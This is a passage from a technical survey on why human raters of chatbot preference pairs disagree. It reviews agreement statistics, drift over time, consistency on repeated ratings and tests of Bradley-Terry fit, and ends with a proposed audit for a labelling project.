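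Some published agreement rates are much higher. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 over 40,476 samples. (The weighting penalizes large differences between ratings more than small ones.) Such figures depend on which samples the developers kept. The published version of HelpSteer2, the dataset's predecessor, leaves out samples with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, put those samples back and found a weighted kappa of 0.389.

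### What divides raters

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and a second dataset, MultiPref, whose developers had previously released only combined labels.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Task | Compare two responses | Score each response from 1 to 5 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
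| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

A pair of responses counts as diverging if raters disagree about which is better and at least one rater has more than a slight preference. The share of such pairs depends on how many people rate each one. If everyone had the same preference but made a mistake 12% of the time, four raters would split on 40% of pairs, close to the 39% that diverge in MultiPref, and ten raters would split on 72%. So the 39% alone is not evidence that raters want different things.

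To find out why raters diverged, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and gave each one or more of ten causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
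| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model says it can do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Many of the disagreements are easy to understand. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model described itself as a reliable server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

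Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. The table supports this, but its error category covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which some raters miss and others consider less serious. The 14% and 24% therefore don't estimate how often raters make mistakes. A misclick can't be seen in the text, and someone who later looks for a reason for the disagreement will usually find one, because two responses nearly always differ in length or format. The researchers coded only pairs on which raters diverged. Coding pairs on which they agreed would show how often the same differences occur without causing disagreement.

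The causes also overlap, so each column adds up to about 160%. When a pair has two causes, the table can't show which one mattered. Three of the researchers coded 50 further pairs from each dataset to check their categories. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is moderate agreement. A measure that gives credit for partly matching sets came to 0.68 and 0.62. The broad conclusion that length and format divide people is more reliable than any single percentage.

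### Can a model predict which pairs divide people?

If all disagreement came from random slips at a constant rate, the text of a pair wouldn't help predict whether its raters would disagree. Zhang and colleagues ran experiments that offer a test of this. They trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each dataset, using either majority labels or every label as a separate example, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs.

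On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave the response it favored a 79% chance of being preferred, on average. Training on all labels lowered this to 67%. Both models were about as confident on pairs where raters diverged, so training on all labels lowered confidence overall without lowering it much more on those pairs.

The researchers then trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response. One predicts a mean and a variance, like the Gaussian model in the previous section, but also uses the strength of each preference. It predicts a tie if two rewards differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a strong preference if they differ by more. Training matches the predicted share of each answer to the raters' actual answers. Another model, for HelpSteer2 only, predicts how many raters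 will give a response each score from 1 to 5.

The table compares the models on accuracy and AUROC. AUROC here is the chance that a model ranks a random pair with strong preferences on both sides as more divisive than a random pair the raters agreed on. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
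| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On each dataset, the best distributional model improves AUROC by about 0.16. This doesn't reduce accuracy on MultiPref, but on HelpSteer2 accuracy falls by about two points. Rating errors that are equally likely on every pair can't explain the improvement, because the models' only input is text. But the signal is modest, since the best model on MultiPref still gets the order wrong 38% of the time.

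The Bradley-Terry results are also weak evidence against the idea that raters mostly disagree on close calls. For those models, Zhang and colleagues used a small reward gap to identify divisive pairs. If diverging pairs were mainly close calls, this method should have scored above 0.5, but it scored slightly below.

Labels from AI judges obscure this kind of disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge MultiPref pairs, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where human raters diverged and 73.1% of the pairs where they agreed. When raters diverged over a response that complied and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A developer who used only this judge's labels would see a fairly clear preference for complying and little sign that people were divided.

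### Asking the same rater again

Asking raters the same question twice gives a more direct measurement. If two people disagree with each other more often than one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, the gap measures lasting differences between raters, as an earlier section showed. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates. It describes a site where researchers compare AI-written answers to questions about scientific literature. For 100 comparisons in each of four fields, a second expert with a similar background also voted. Experts also repeated comparisons they had judged at least two weeks earlier.

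| Field | Two experts disagree | One expert's two votes disagree | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural science | 18% | 6% | 12 points |
| Healthcare | 13% | 9% | 4 points |
| Humanities and social science | 22% | 4% | 18 points |
| Engineering | 18% | 7% | 11 points |

Averaged over fields, experts disagree with themselves on repeated comparisons a little over a third as often as they disagree with each other. Lasting differences between experts make up the rest of the disagreement between them. Humanities experts disagree with each other most and with themselves least, as we would expect if they hold settled but different views. Each field has only 100 comparisons, so the gap in healthcare could be due to chance.

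These numbers could be wrong in either direction. Some experts may have remembered their earlier votes, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Choosing a second expert with a similar background probably reduced disagreement between people. Zhao and colleagues also removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points from the answers, so one common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 was mostly absent.

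*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by dividing the variation in a set of human labels into parts. In its case study, individual annotators had stable tendencies and certain pairs consistently agreed or disagreed, patterns that independent mistakes wouldn't produce.

Other raters are much less consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to choose between two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one answer used personal information about them. Ten participants repeated their choices three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%, the rate expected if people chose one response in each pair with 80% probability and the other with 20%. Answering "about the same" the second time also counted as a change. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called the preferred response "much better" and 58.6% when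 they had called it "slightly better".

The difference between strong and slight preferences fits Agranov and Ortoleva's finding that people mostly change their minds on close calls. But it is based on only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences from ten people, and chance could produce a difference of that size. The task may also be unusually hard to answer consistently, because whether an assistant should mention something personal could depend on the user's mood. Each participant judged answers written for them, so with no second rater to compare with, the 32% of changed answers can't be split into parts the way the disagreement in SciArena can.

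*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) included hidden repeats in an even more openly subjective task, labelling contrasting phrases in research papers as annoying or not. One annotator gave the same label on 61 of 80 repeats, and the other on 67.

### Answers without a settled preference

Surveys raise the same problem, and Ghafouri and colleagues draw on two ideas from survey research. One is the non-attitude, an answer that someone with no opinion gives to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They trace the idea to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly correlated.

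A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. The person does care about something relevant, but the wording and setting affect the answer. People choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. They may also choose one option but give the other a higher score. HelpSteer2 infers preferences from separate scores, so its labels could differ from the choices the same people would make directly.

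People without an opinion pull the preference probability toward one half if they choose at random, or toward the first or longer response if they choose by position or length. Preferences that people construct when asked can instead average out to something useful, such as how often people favour a response under typical conditions, provided the labelling conditions are typical.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistently the same person rated similar prompts in two datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, both on scales of about 100 points. They called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which happened in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

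Both percentages are imperfect measures of instability. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases involved identical responses to identical prompts, and a rater may have good reason to score different responses differently. A robustness check in the paper's appendix, which uses the same similarity threshold but 43,933 pairs, gives 54.9% for PRISM instead of 19.9%.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people, and the researchers expected ratings to differ on four of the pairs. In one of those four, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asked about teenagers. On the other three pairs, whose prompts had equivalent meanings, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

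Those three pairs are better evidence than the overall rate. On two harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart. On two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did, and one person rated them 100 and 0. The average rating was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other. Random slips would average out over 91 people, so the wording probably moved many of them in the same direction.

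For PRISM, the researchers also examined 44 cases in which one person had rated exactly the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They sorted these by the probable cause:

| Classification | Cases | Example | Ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
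| Measurement problem | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

The table can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers chose only inconsistent cases and left out everyone who gave the same rating twice. The classification also depends on their judgement, since they called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content. It isn't surprising, then, that all 18 cases with greetings and other generic content were classified that way.

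Some of the inconsistency may come from the rating scale rather than the raters' opinions. A rater with no complaint about "Hi there! How can I help you today?" could reasonably give it 50 for being ordinary or 100 for being faultless. Asking raters to choose between two responses avoids this problem. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared both methods for aesthetic judgements and found that annotators agreed more closely when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. Some annotators used the highest and lowest scores only 10% of the time, while others used them as much as 81% of the time.

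### Does inconsistency lean in one direction?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the results. In PluriHarms, less consistent raters tended to give milder harm ratings (the correlation between inconsistency and harm rating was $-0.65$). The more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

Here, "inconsistency" means the spread of a person's ratings across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, divided by the spread of their ratings across randomly chosen prompts. A rater who gives a mild prompt 20 and a severe one 90 may be distinguishing between them carefully, while a stricter rater gives them 85 and 95. The first rater has the larger spread and the lower average, so a correlation between inconsistency and lower ratings could appear even if both raters would repeat their ratings exactly. Dividing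 by each person's overall spread removes some of this effect, but may not remove all of it.

They report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Their simulations used panels of five raters and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent half could vote, and 11 when only the less consistent half could. So the choice of raters matters a lot for small panels. But the filter also selects stricter raters, and the experiment doesn't show that their verdicts are more accurate. The filter could remove a lenient minority, just as Dawid-Skene gives less weight to raters who prefer detailed answers.

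These results are a good reason to check whether preferences are stable, particularly on questions of harm or values. They don't give an error rate for ordinary pairwise labels, many of which Ghafouri and colleagues expect to fit the standard model.

Wu tested pairwise choices with a method from psychology. Fifty participants chose the better of two chatbot responses and then explained their choice. In four trials per participant, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants failed to notice in 91% of these 200 trials, and some defended the rejected response in detail. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the other, incorrect answer as specific and accurate.

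This shows that people's explanations are poor evidence of a settled preference. It is weaker evidence about the labels, because the participants never saw the two responses side by side again. Someone can choose a response for good reasons, forget its details, and accept a plausible substitute. Some participants who hadn't reported a swap even gave explanations that matched their original choice. Asking the participants to choose again would have shown whether their preferences had changed.

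### Drift over time

The stable-target assumption also requires a rater's standards to stay the same during labelling. In the largest test of this, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters didn't know which models they were judging, and could choose either answer, a tie, or "both are bad".

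For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It rose in all 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Changes in who was voting don't explain this, because the share rose by 1.90 points a month for the same voter, identified by network address. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The trend remained after controlling for the language, topic and difficulty of prompts.

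Comparisons between the two models were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that voters reject both answers when neither meets a threshold for quality, so raising the threshold produces more rejections, but voters don't need a threshold to choose the better answer.

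This is reassuring for datasets of pairwise labels, though the average could stay flat even if individual voters' tastes moved in opposite directions. Labels that record whether a response is good enough are a bigger concern, because the same label can mean something different a year later.

Agreement can fall quickly within a single labelling project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also began giving longer runs of the same label, which suggests they were paying less attention. Neither tweet length nor labelling speed explained the decline.

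Timing was the best predictor of agreement. When all three students labelled a tweet within one minute of each other, kappa was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the delays to exams and deadlines. Alternatively, students who labelled the same tweets at the same time may have been sitting together and discussing them. They couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but the timestamps don't rule out conversation. If they did talk, 0.98 would be too high, and 0.65 would be closer to what independent raters produce.

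Drift can also happen between sessions. In the study of annoying phrases, one annotator called 5.6% of recent items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on another day, with no trend within either batch. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the second began, which may have influenced the annotator.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Treating disagreement as noise should work best on tasks with checkable answers, where agreement is generally higher. In the data on research reports, kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes a comparison task with four set criteria as objectively decidable. On that task, three annotators gave identical labels on 70 of 100 items and three different labels on five, with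 a kappa of 0.71.

High agreement doesn't prove that a task has right answers, since detailed criteria can also lead people to apply the same arbitrary rule. Image labels with known answers are a clearer case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses CIFAR-10H, for which 2,571 online workers sorted 10,000 small photographs into categories such as cats and ships, giving each image about 51 labels. Their average accuracy was 94.9%. With so many labels and so few mistakes, a majority vote will nearly always be right, and a dissenting label is usually an error.

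Even here, error rates change over time. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 images, then became much less accurate, and failed four of ten attention checks. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered, while passing eight of the ten checks. The researchers chose these workers because their accuracy changed, so they don't show how common such drift is. With 51 labels per image, one tired worker hardly affects the majority, but in a preference dataset with one label per pair, every careless label would go straight into training.

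## How can the assumption be tested on a dataset?

Having one label per pair gives almost no information about why raters disagree, so most tests need extra labels. Having a second rater label some of the pairs costs the least, and collecting dozens of votes on the same pair costs the most. Each test checks only part of the stable-target assumption, and a dataset can pass several of them even though its raters want different things.

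### Agreement rates

As before, suppose that every pair has a correct answer and each rater independently misses it with the same probability $e$. If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, then

$$2e(1-e) = 0.27, \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{0.46}}{2} \approx 0.16.$$

The 0.46 is kappa when the two answers are equally common. Bucarelli and colleagues derive the general formula, which for two answers is $e = (1-\sqrt{\kappa})/2$, and use such estimates to correct a model's training loss. They assume that all raters have the same error rates, that errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed, and that no item is harder than another with the same answer. Without those assumptions, 73% agreement is compatible with very different error rates:

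| What produces 73% agreement | Average error rate |
| --- | --- |
| Every pair has a correct answer and is equally hard | 16% |
| 46% of pairs are obvious, and raters guess on the rest | 27% |
| 10% of pairs mislead everyone, and the rest are equally hard | 27% |
| On every pair, 16% of people firmly prefer the less popular response | 0% |

If errors are independent and raters do no worse than guessing on any pair, the average can range from 16% to 27%. The last row is possible without any errors.

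With three raters, a developer can drop the assumption that they are equally careful. Under the other assumptions, the kappa between raters 1 and 2 is $(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their error rates. If the three pairs of raters agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, the kappas are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and solving the three equations gives error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Bucarelli and colleagues extend their method to unequal raters in a similar way, but warn that the estimates become more sensitive to noise in the agreement rates.

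Kappa corrects for agreement that arises because one answer is common. Two raters who each say "yes" to 95% of items at random agree 90.5% of the time, and their kappa is zero. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025), three AI models judged answers against several criteria. On one criterion, they agreed on a high share of the answers but had low kappas, because one verdict was far more common than the other.

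Kappa doesn't correct for agreement that arises because raters share a reason for their choices. If raters ignore the content and pick the longer response 84% of the time, they agree on 73% of pairs. When the longer response is equally likely to appear first or second, a kappa computed from the labels "first" and "second" is 0.46. If we recode the same labels as "longer" and "shorter", chance agreement rises to 73% and kappa falls to zero. Recoding requires no new labels and is worth doing for any feature that might sway raters, although a real preference for longer answers would produce the same drop in kappa.

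### Splitting the variance

A second rater's label shows how often people disagree, and a later repeat from the first rater shows how much of that disagreement lasts. Let $D_b$ be how often two raters disagree and $D_w$ how often one rater's two answers disagree. If the order of the responses is random, half of all labels favour the first response, so a label coded as 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25. That variance splits into three parts. Here they are for $D_b = 27\%$ and $D_w = 12\%$:

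| Source of variation | Formula | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between pairs | $\tfrac14 - D_b/2$ | 0.115 | 46% |
| Between raters, on the same pair | $(D_b - D_w)/2$ | 0.075 | 30% |
| Within a rater | $D_w/2$ | 0.060 | 24% |

The share between pairs equals kappa. The last two rows make up the disagreement, and a little over half of it comes from lasting differences between raters. A second rater alone lets us estimate only the sum of these two rows.

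The same figures show how reliable a vote share is. With five raters per pair, the disagreement variance of 0.135 falls to 0.027, so differences between pairs account for $0.115/(0.115+0.027)$, or 81%, of the variance in vote shares. Statisticians call this proportion a generalizability coefficient. A value this high means that another five raters from the same pool would produce similar vote shares, which can be true even if the pool is deeply split.

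*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to seven AI models that scored the same texts for several qualities. On average, differences between the texts explained only 34.4% of the variation in scores, though for sentiment they explained 74%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges scored responses to 29 questions 50 times each. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance, and differences between a judge's repeated scores on the same question accounted for the other 44.7%. The paper attributes the 55.3% to real differences in quality. I think this goes too far, because a judge that reliably overrates long answers would also add to the variance between questions.

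Small samples often weaken repeat tests. The 68% consistency that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports has a 95% range of about 57% to 79%, and the range would probably be wider if it accounted for only ten people supplying the repeats. The researchers still relied on the lower consistency of "slightly better" choices in deciding to train and test their model only on "much better" ones, which left 291 of the 673 pairs with a stated preference.

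### Swapping the order and rewording the question

Showing a rater the same pair twice in the same order can't reveal whether they always favour the first response. If the display order is random, the developer can check for a shared bias towards the first or second response without buying more labels, by counting how often the first response wins. With 10,000 labels and no shared bias, that rate should be within about one percentage point of 50%. But opposite biases cancel out in this count, so finding individual biases requires showing the same rater the same pair in reverse order.

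The swapped repeats need a comparison with ordinary ones, because raters change their minds anyway. Suppose a rater picks $a$ with probability $P_1$ when it comes first and $P_2$ when it comes second. The two answers disagree more often across orders than within an order, and the excess is exactly

$$P_1(1-P_2)+P_2(1-P_1) - \big[P_1(1-P_1)+P_2(1-P_2)\big] = (P_1-P_2)^2.$$

If raters contradict themselves on 12% of comparisons repeated in the same order and 20% of those repeated with the responses swapped, the difference is 8 percentage points. The order of the responses then typically changes the chance of picking a given response by $\sqrt{0.08}$, or about 28 percentage points.

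The same calculation works when the question is reworded, with $P_1$ and $P_2$ as the chances under the two versions. Ghafouri and colleagues ran a small survey with minor changes to the wording of prompts, and about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to content with the same meaning. It is difficult to write two versions that mean the same thing. A rater asked for the "better" response may have good reason to answer differently when asked for the "more helpful" one.

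Ghafouri and colleagues also used people's demographics, ideology, psychology and behaviour to try to predict who would be inconsistent, but these factors explained almost none of the inconsistency. A developer therefore can't audit only the raters whose profiles suggest they will be inconsistent.

### Predicted probabilities and vote shares

With many votes on the same pair, researchers can check the reward model's probabilities directly by comparing its prediction for each pair with the vote share. This is better than the usual calibration check, which compares averages over groups of pairs with similar predictions and can hide large errors that cancel within a group.

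Even a perfect prediction will miss the vote share by some amount. At a preference probability of 0.7, the share among 20 votes has a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the typical gap between prediction and vote share is 14 points, subtracting the squares leaves a typical model error of about 10 points. Equivalently, for a pair with $n$ votes, a vote share $\hat p$ and a prediction $q$, the quantity

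$$\frac{n(\hat p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

should average 1 if the predictions are right and the votes are independent. A higher average means that either the predictions are wrong or the votes aren't independent, perhaps because a few people cast many of them.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for Chatbot Arena, where each pair consists of two AI models rather than two responses. The average was 1.71 in a dataset of 1.8 million votes from 2023 and 2024, and 1.13 in a smaller one from 2025. The paper also compared the direct odds between two models with the odds implied by their results against shared opponents. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, plotting one against the other on a log scale should give a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models but 1.28 for two versions of the same model. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7%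 of their 7,797 decisive contests, while results against other models implied 60.3%.

A likely explanation is that two similar models differ in only a few respects, so voters can see more easily which is better. In Thurstone's terms, the random parts of the two impressions are correlated and partly cancel. But the pattern could also arise if voters value different things and related models share the features voters disagree about. Bakshi and colleagues say the Arena data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

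Correcting the misfit barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but the misfit matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new model beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 votes comparing the two models directly were enough to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimates based on contests with other models stayed off by 2.5 percentage points, no matter how many votes were used.

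### Cycles and lack of fit

If raters compare several responses to one prompt in all possible pairs, a developer can test whether any set of scores fits their choices. The oldest method, which Kendall and Smith published in 1940, takes the majority winner of each pair and counts the triples that form a cycle, such as $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$. With eight responses there are 56 triples, and about 14 would be cycles if every vote were a coin toss. A count far below 14 is therefore evidence of some common order.

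The count is a poor measure of fit to the Bradley-Terry model. Three equally good responses fit the model perfectly but produce a cycle a quarter of the time, even with thousands of votes. The 75–75–60 example, in which raters prefer $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ 75% of the time but $A$ to $C$ only 60%, has no cycle and doesn't fit. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, use a decomposition that shows what the count leaves out. It splits the log-odds into differences between scores and a part that runs around the triangle:

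| Pair | Log-odds | From scores | From the cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $A$ over $B$ | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| $B$ over $C$ | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| $A$ over $C$ | 0.41 | 1.00 | $-0.60$ |

The cyclic part is large, but on the last pair the scores outweigh it, so the majorities still form an order.

Cycles in raw vote shares can also arise by chance, and a search through many triples will usually find a few. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists three early chatbots in Arena data whose win rates violate even weak stochastic transitivity, although one model in the data beats all the others.

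A lack-of-fit test combines the sizes of all the discrepancies between the data and the fitted scores. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) fit a score to each item, square the gap between each pair's observed average and its fitted value, and add up the squares, weighting each by the pair's number of comparisons. They then compare the total with what chance would produce if the scores fitted. In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and a small cyclic part, their test detected the misfit 82% of the time, compared with 8% for the Kendall-Smith count, which is barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

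They developed the test for outcomes with a size, such as a winning margin. They also give a Bradley-Terry version for either-or labels, which replaces the averages with vote shares and fitted probabilities, but they describe this version as not fully satisfactory because it ignores the special form of either-or data.

The test also needs loops in the comparisons. If raters compare $A$ with $B$ and $B$ with $C$ but never $A$ with $C$, then for any result there is a set of scores that fits it perfectly. An ordinary preference dataset, with two responses per prompt and one label per pair, has no loops, so this test can't be run on it.

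The study's real data cover nine seasons of American professional basketball, and the test rejected a single set of team scores in every season. The teams in cycles changed a good deal between seasons. A team in a cycle one season had about a 51% chance of being in one the next, compared with 39% for other teams. A basketball game has no raters, so differences in taste can't explain the misfit. Presumably some teams' styles of play work better against particular opponents.

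*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) repeatedly split the votes in Arena data in half, fitted scores to one half and measured the misfit on the other. The misfit exceeded a threshold set for 5% false alarms in about 10% of splits with small groups of models and about 60% with 21 models. More models make the test more sensitive, so this doesn't necessarily mean that larger groups fit worse. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) proved that when every pair has equally many votes, the smallest detectable misfit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$, for $n$ items and $k$ votes per pair. The 2025 test also kept track of which model's answer came first, so an effect of order would count as misfit too.

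All these tests assume at the start that the model fits, so a small dataset passes easily. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead starts from the hypothesis that the majorities do not form a consistent order. For every three items, the test measures how strongly the votes contradict each of the two possible cycles, and it keeps the smallest value across all triples. A value above 4.23 is evidence for transitivity at the 5% level, however many items there are. If $A$ beats $B$, $B$ beats $C$ and $A$ beats $C$ by 60 votes to 40 each, the value is 4.03, just below the threshold. With 61 votes to 39, it is 4.88. Toyoda has tested the method only in simulations, with the same number of independent votes on every pair.

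### A good fit is not a shared preference

Take the group in which 60% of raters rank three responses $A$, $B$, $C$ and the other 40% rank them $B$, $C$, $A$. With 200 votes on each pair, split in those proportions, Toyoda's statistic is 8.1. The result correctly indicates that the majorities form an order, but 40% of the raters put the majority's favourite last.

The Bradley-Terry fit tests have the same limitation, because the split raters that Sun and colleagues describe produce labels that follow the model exactly.

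A poor fit doesn't prove that raters differ, either. Okahara and colleagues describe two common explanations for cycles. The data may mix several people's consistent rankings, or different pairs may bring out different qualities, which can happen within one rater. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested AI models on several sets of choices, including moral dilemmas about whom to sacrifice. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Every model's choices violated strong stochastic transitivity on every dataset by more than independent noise around a single ordering could explain.

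### What these tests can't find

These tests can't detect a bias that all raters share, such as a mild preference for longer responses. Detecting one requires information from outside the labels, such as pairs with trusted answers.

Differences in how raters read the question are almost as hard to detect. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If each rater applies their reading consistently, repeated labels would show lasting differences between them but not whether they disagree about the responses or about the word. Clearer instructions would settle a disagreement about the word, while a real difference in taste might call for giving different users different answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria, or checking statistically whether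 particular items work differently for different groups. If all the raters misread the word in the same way, the misreading won't show up as a difference in repeated labels.

### A small audit

Suppose a project will collect 30,000 labels from 120 raters. The following audit adds 3,360 labels, or about 11%:

| What to collect | Extra labels | What it measures | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
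| A second rater on 480 random pairs | 480 | Disagreement between raters | ±4 points |
| The first rater again on the same pairs, two weeks later | 480 | Disagreement within a rater | ±3 points |
| Repeats of 480 other pairs in swapped order | 480 | Effect of order | ±5 points |
| Repeats of 480 other pairs with a reworded question | 480 | Effect of wording | ±5 points |
| 20 prompts with three responses each, and 20 raters on every pair | 1,200 | Errors in predicted probabilities | Detects a typical error of 10 points 97% of the time |
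| 240 pairs in which one response is a padded copy of the other | 240 | Shared bias toward length | ±6 points |

The margins are 95% ranges, assuming the disagreement rates used above of 27% between raters, 12% on plain repeats and 20% on swapped or reworded ones. The first two rows together give the gap between $D_b$ and $D_w$ to within about 5 points, so a true gap of 15 points would be easy to detect. For order and wording, the margin applies to the disagreement beyond that on plain repeats.

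Each rater should repeat only four pairs of each kind, mixed in with ordinary work. Collecting forty repeats from each of twelve raters would cost the same, but one unusually careless rater would affect the result ten times as much. For the same reason, the developer should calculate the final margins of error by resampling whole raters instead of single labels.

In the fifth row, no rater should judge two pairs from the same prompt, so that the votes on each prompt are independent. The developer must also keep these prompts out of the reward model's training data. Twenty votes per pair are enough to check the probabilities over all 60 pairs, but not to establish the order of three responses to one prompt unless the votes are lopsided. With 60–40 preferences, Toyoda's test would need roughly 200 votes per pair to succeed four times out of five.

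To make the padded copies, an editor has to lengthen each response without improving it, and the judgement of what counts as an improvement comes from outside the data. If raters pick the padded version 60% of the time, chance is unlikely to explain it. Finally, the developer could interview a dozen raters who often disagree with others but give the same answers when asked again, to find out what they took "helpful" to mean.
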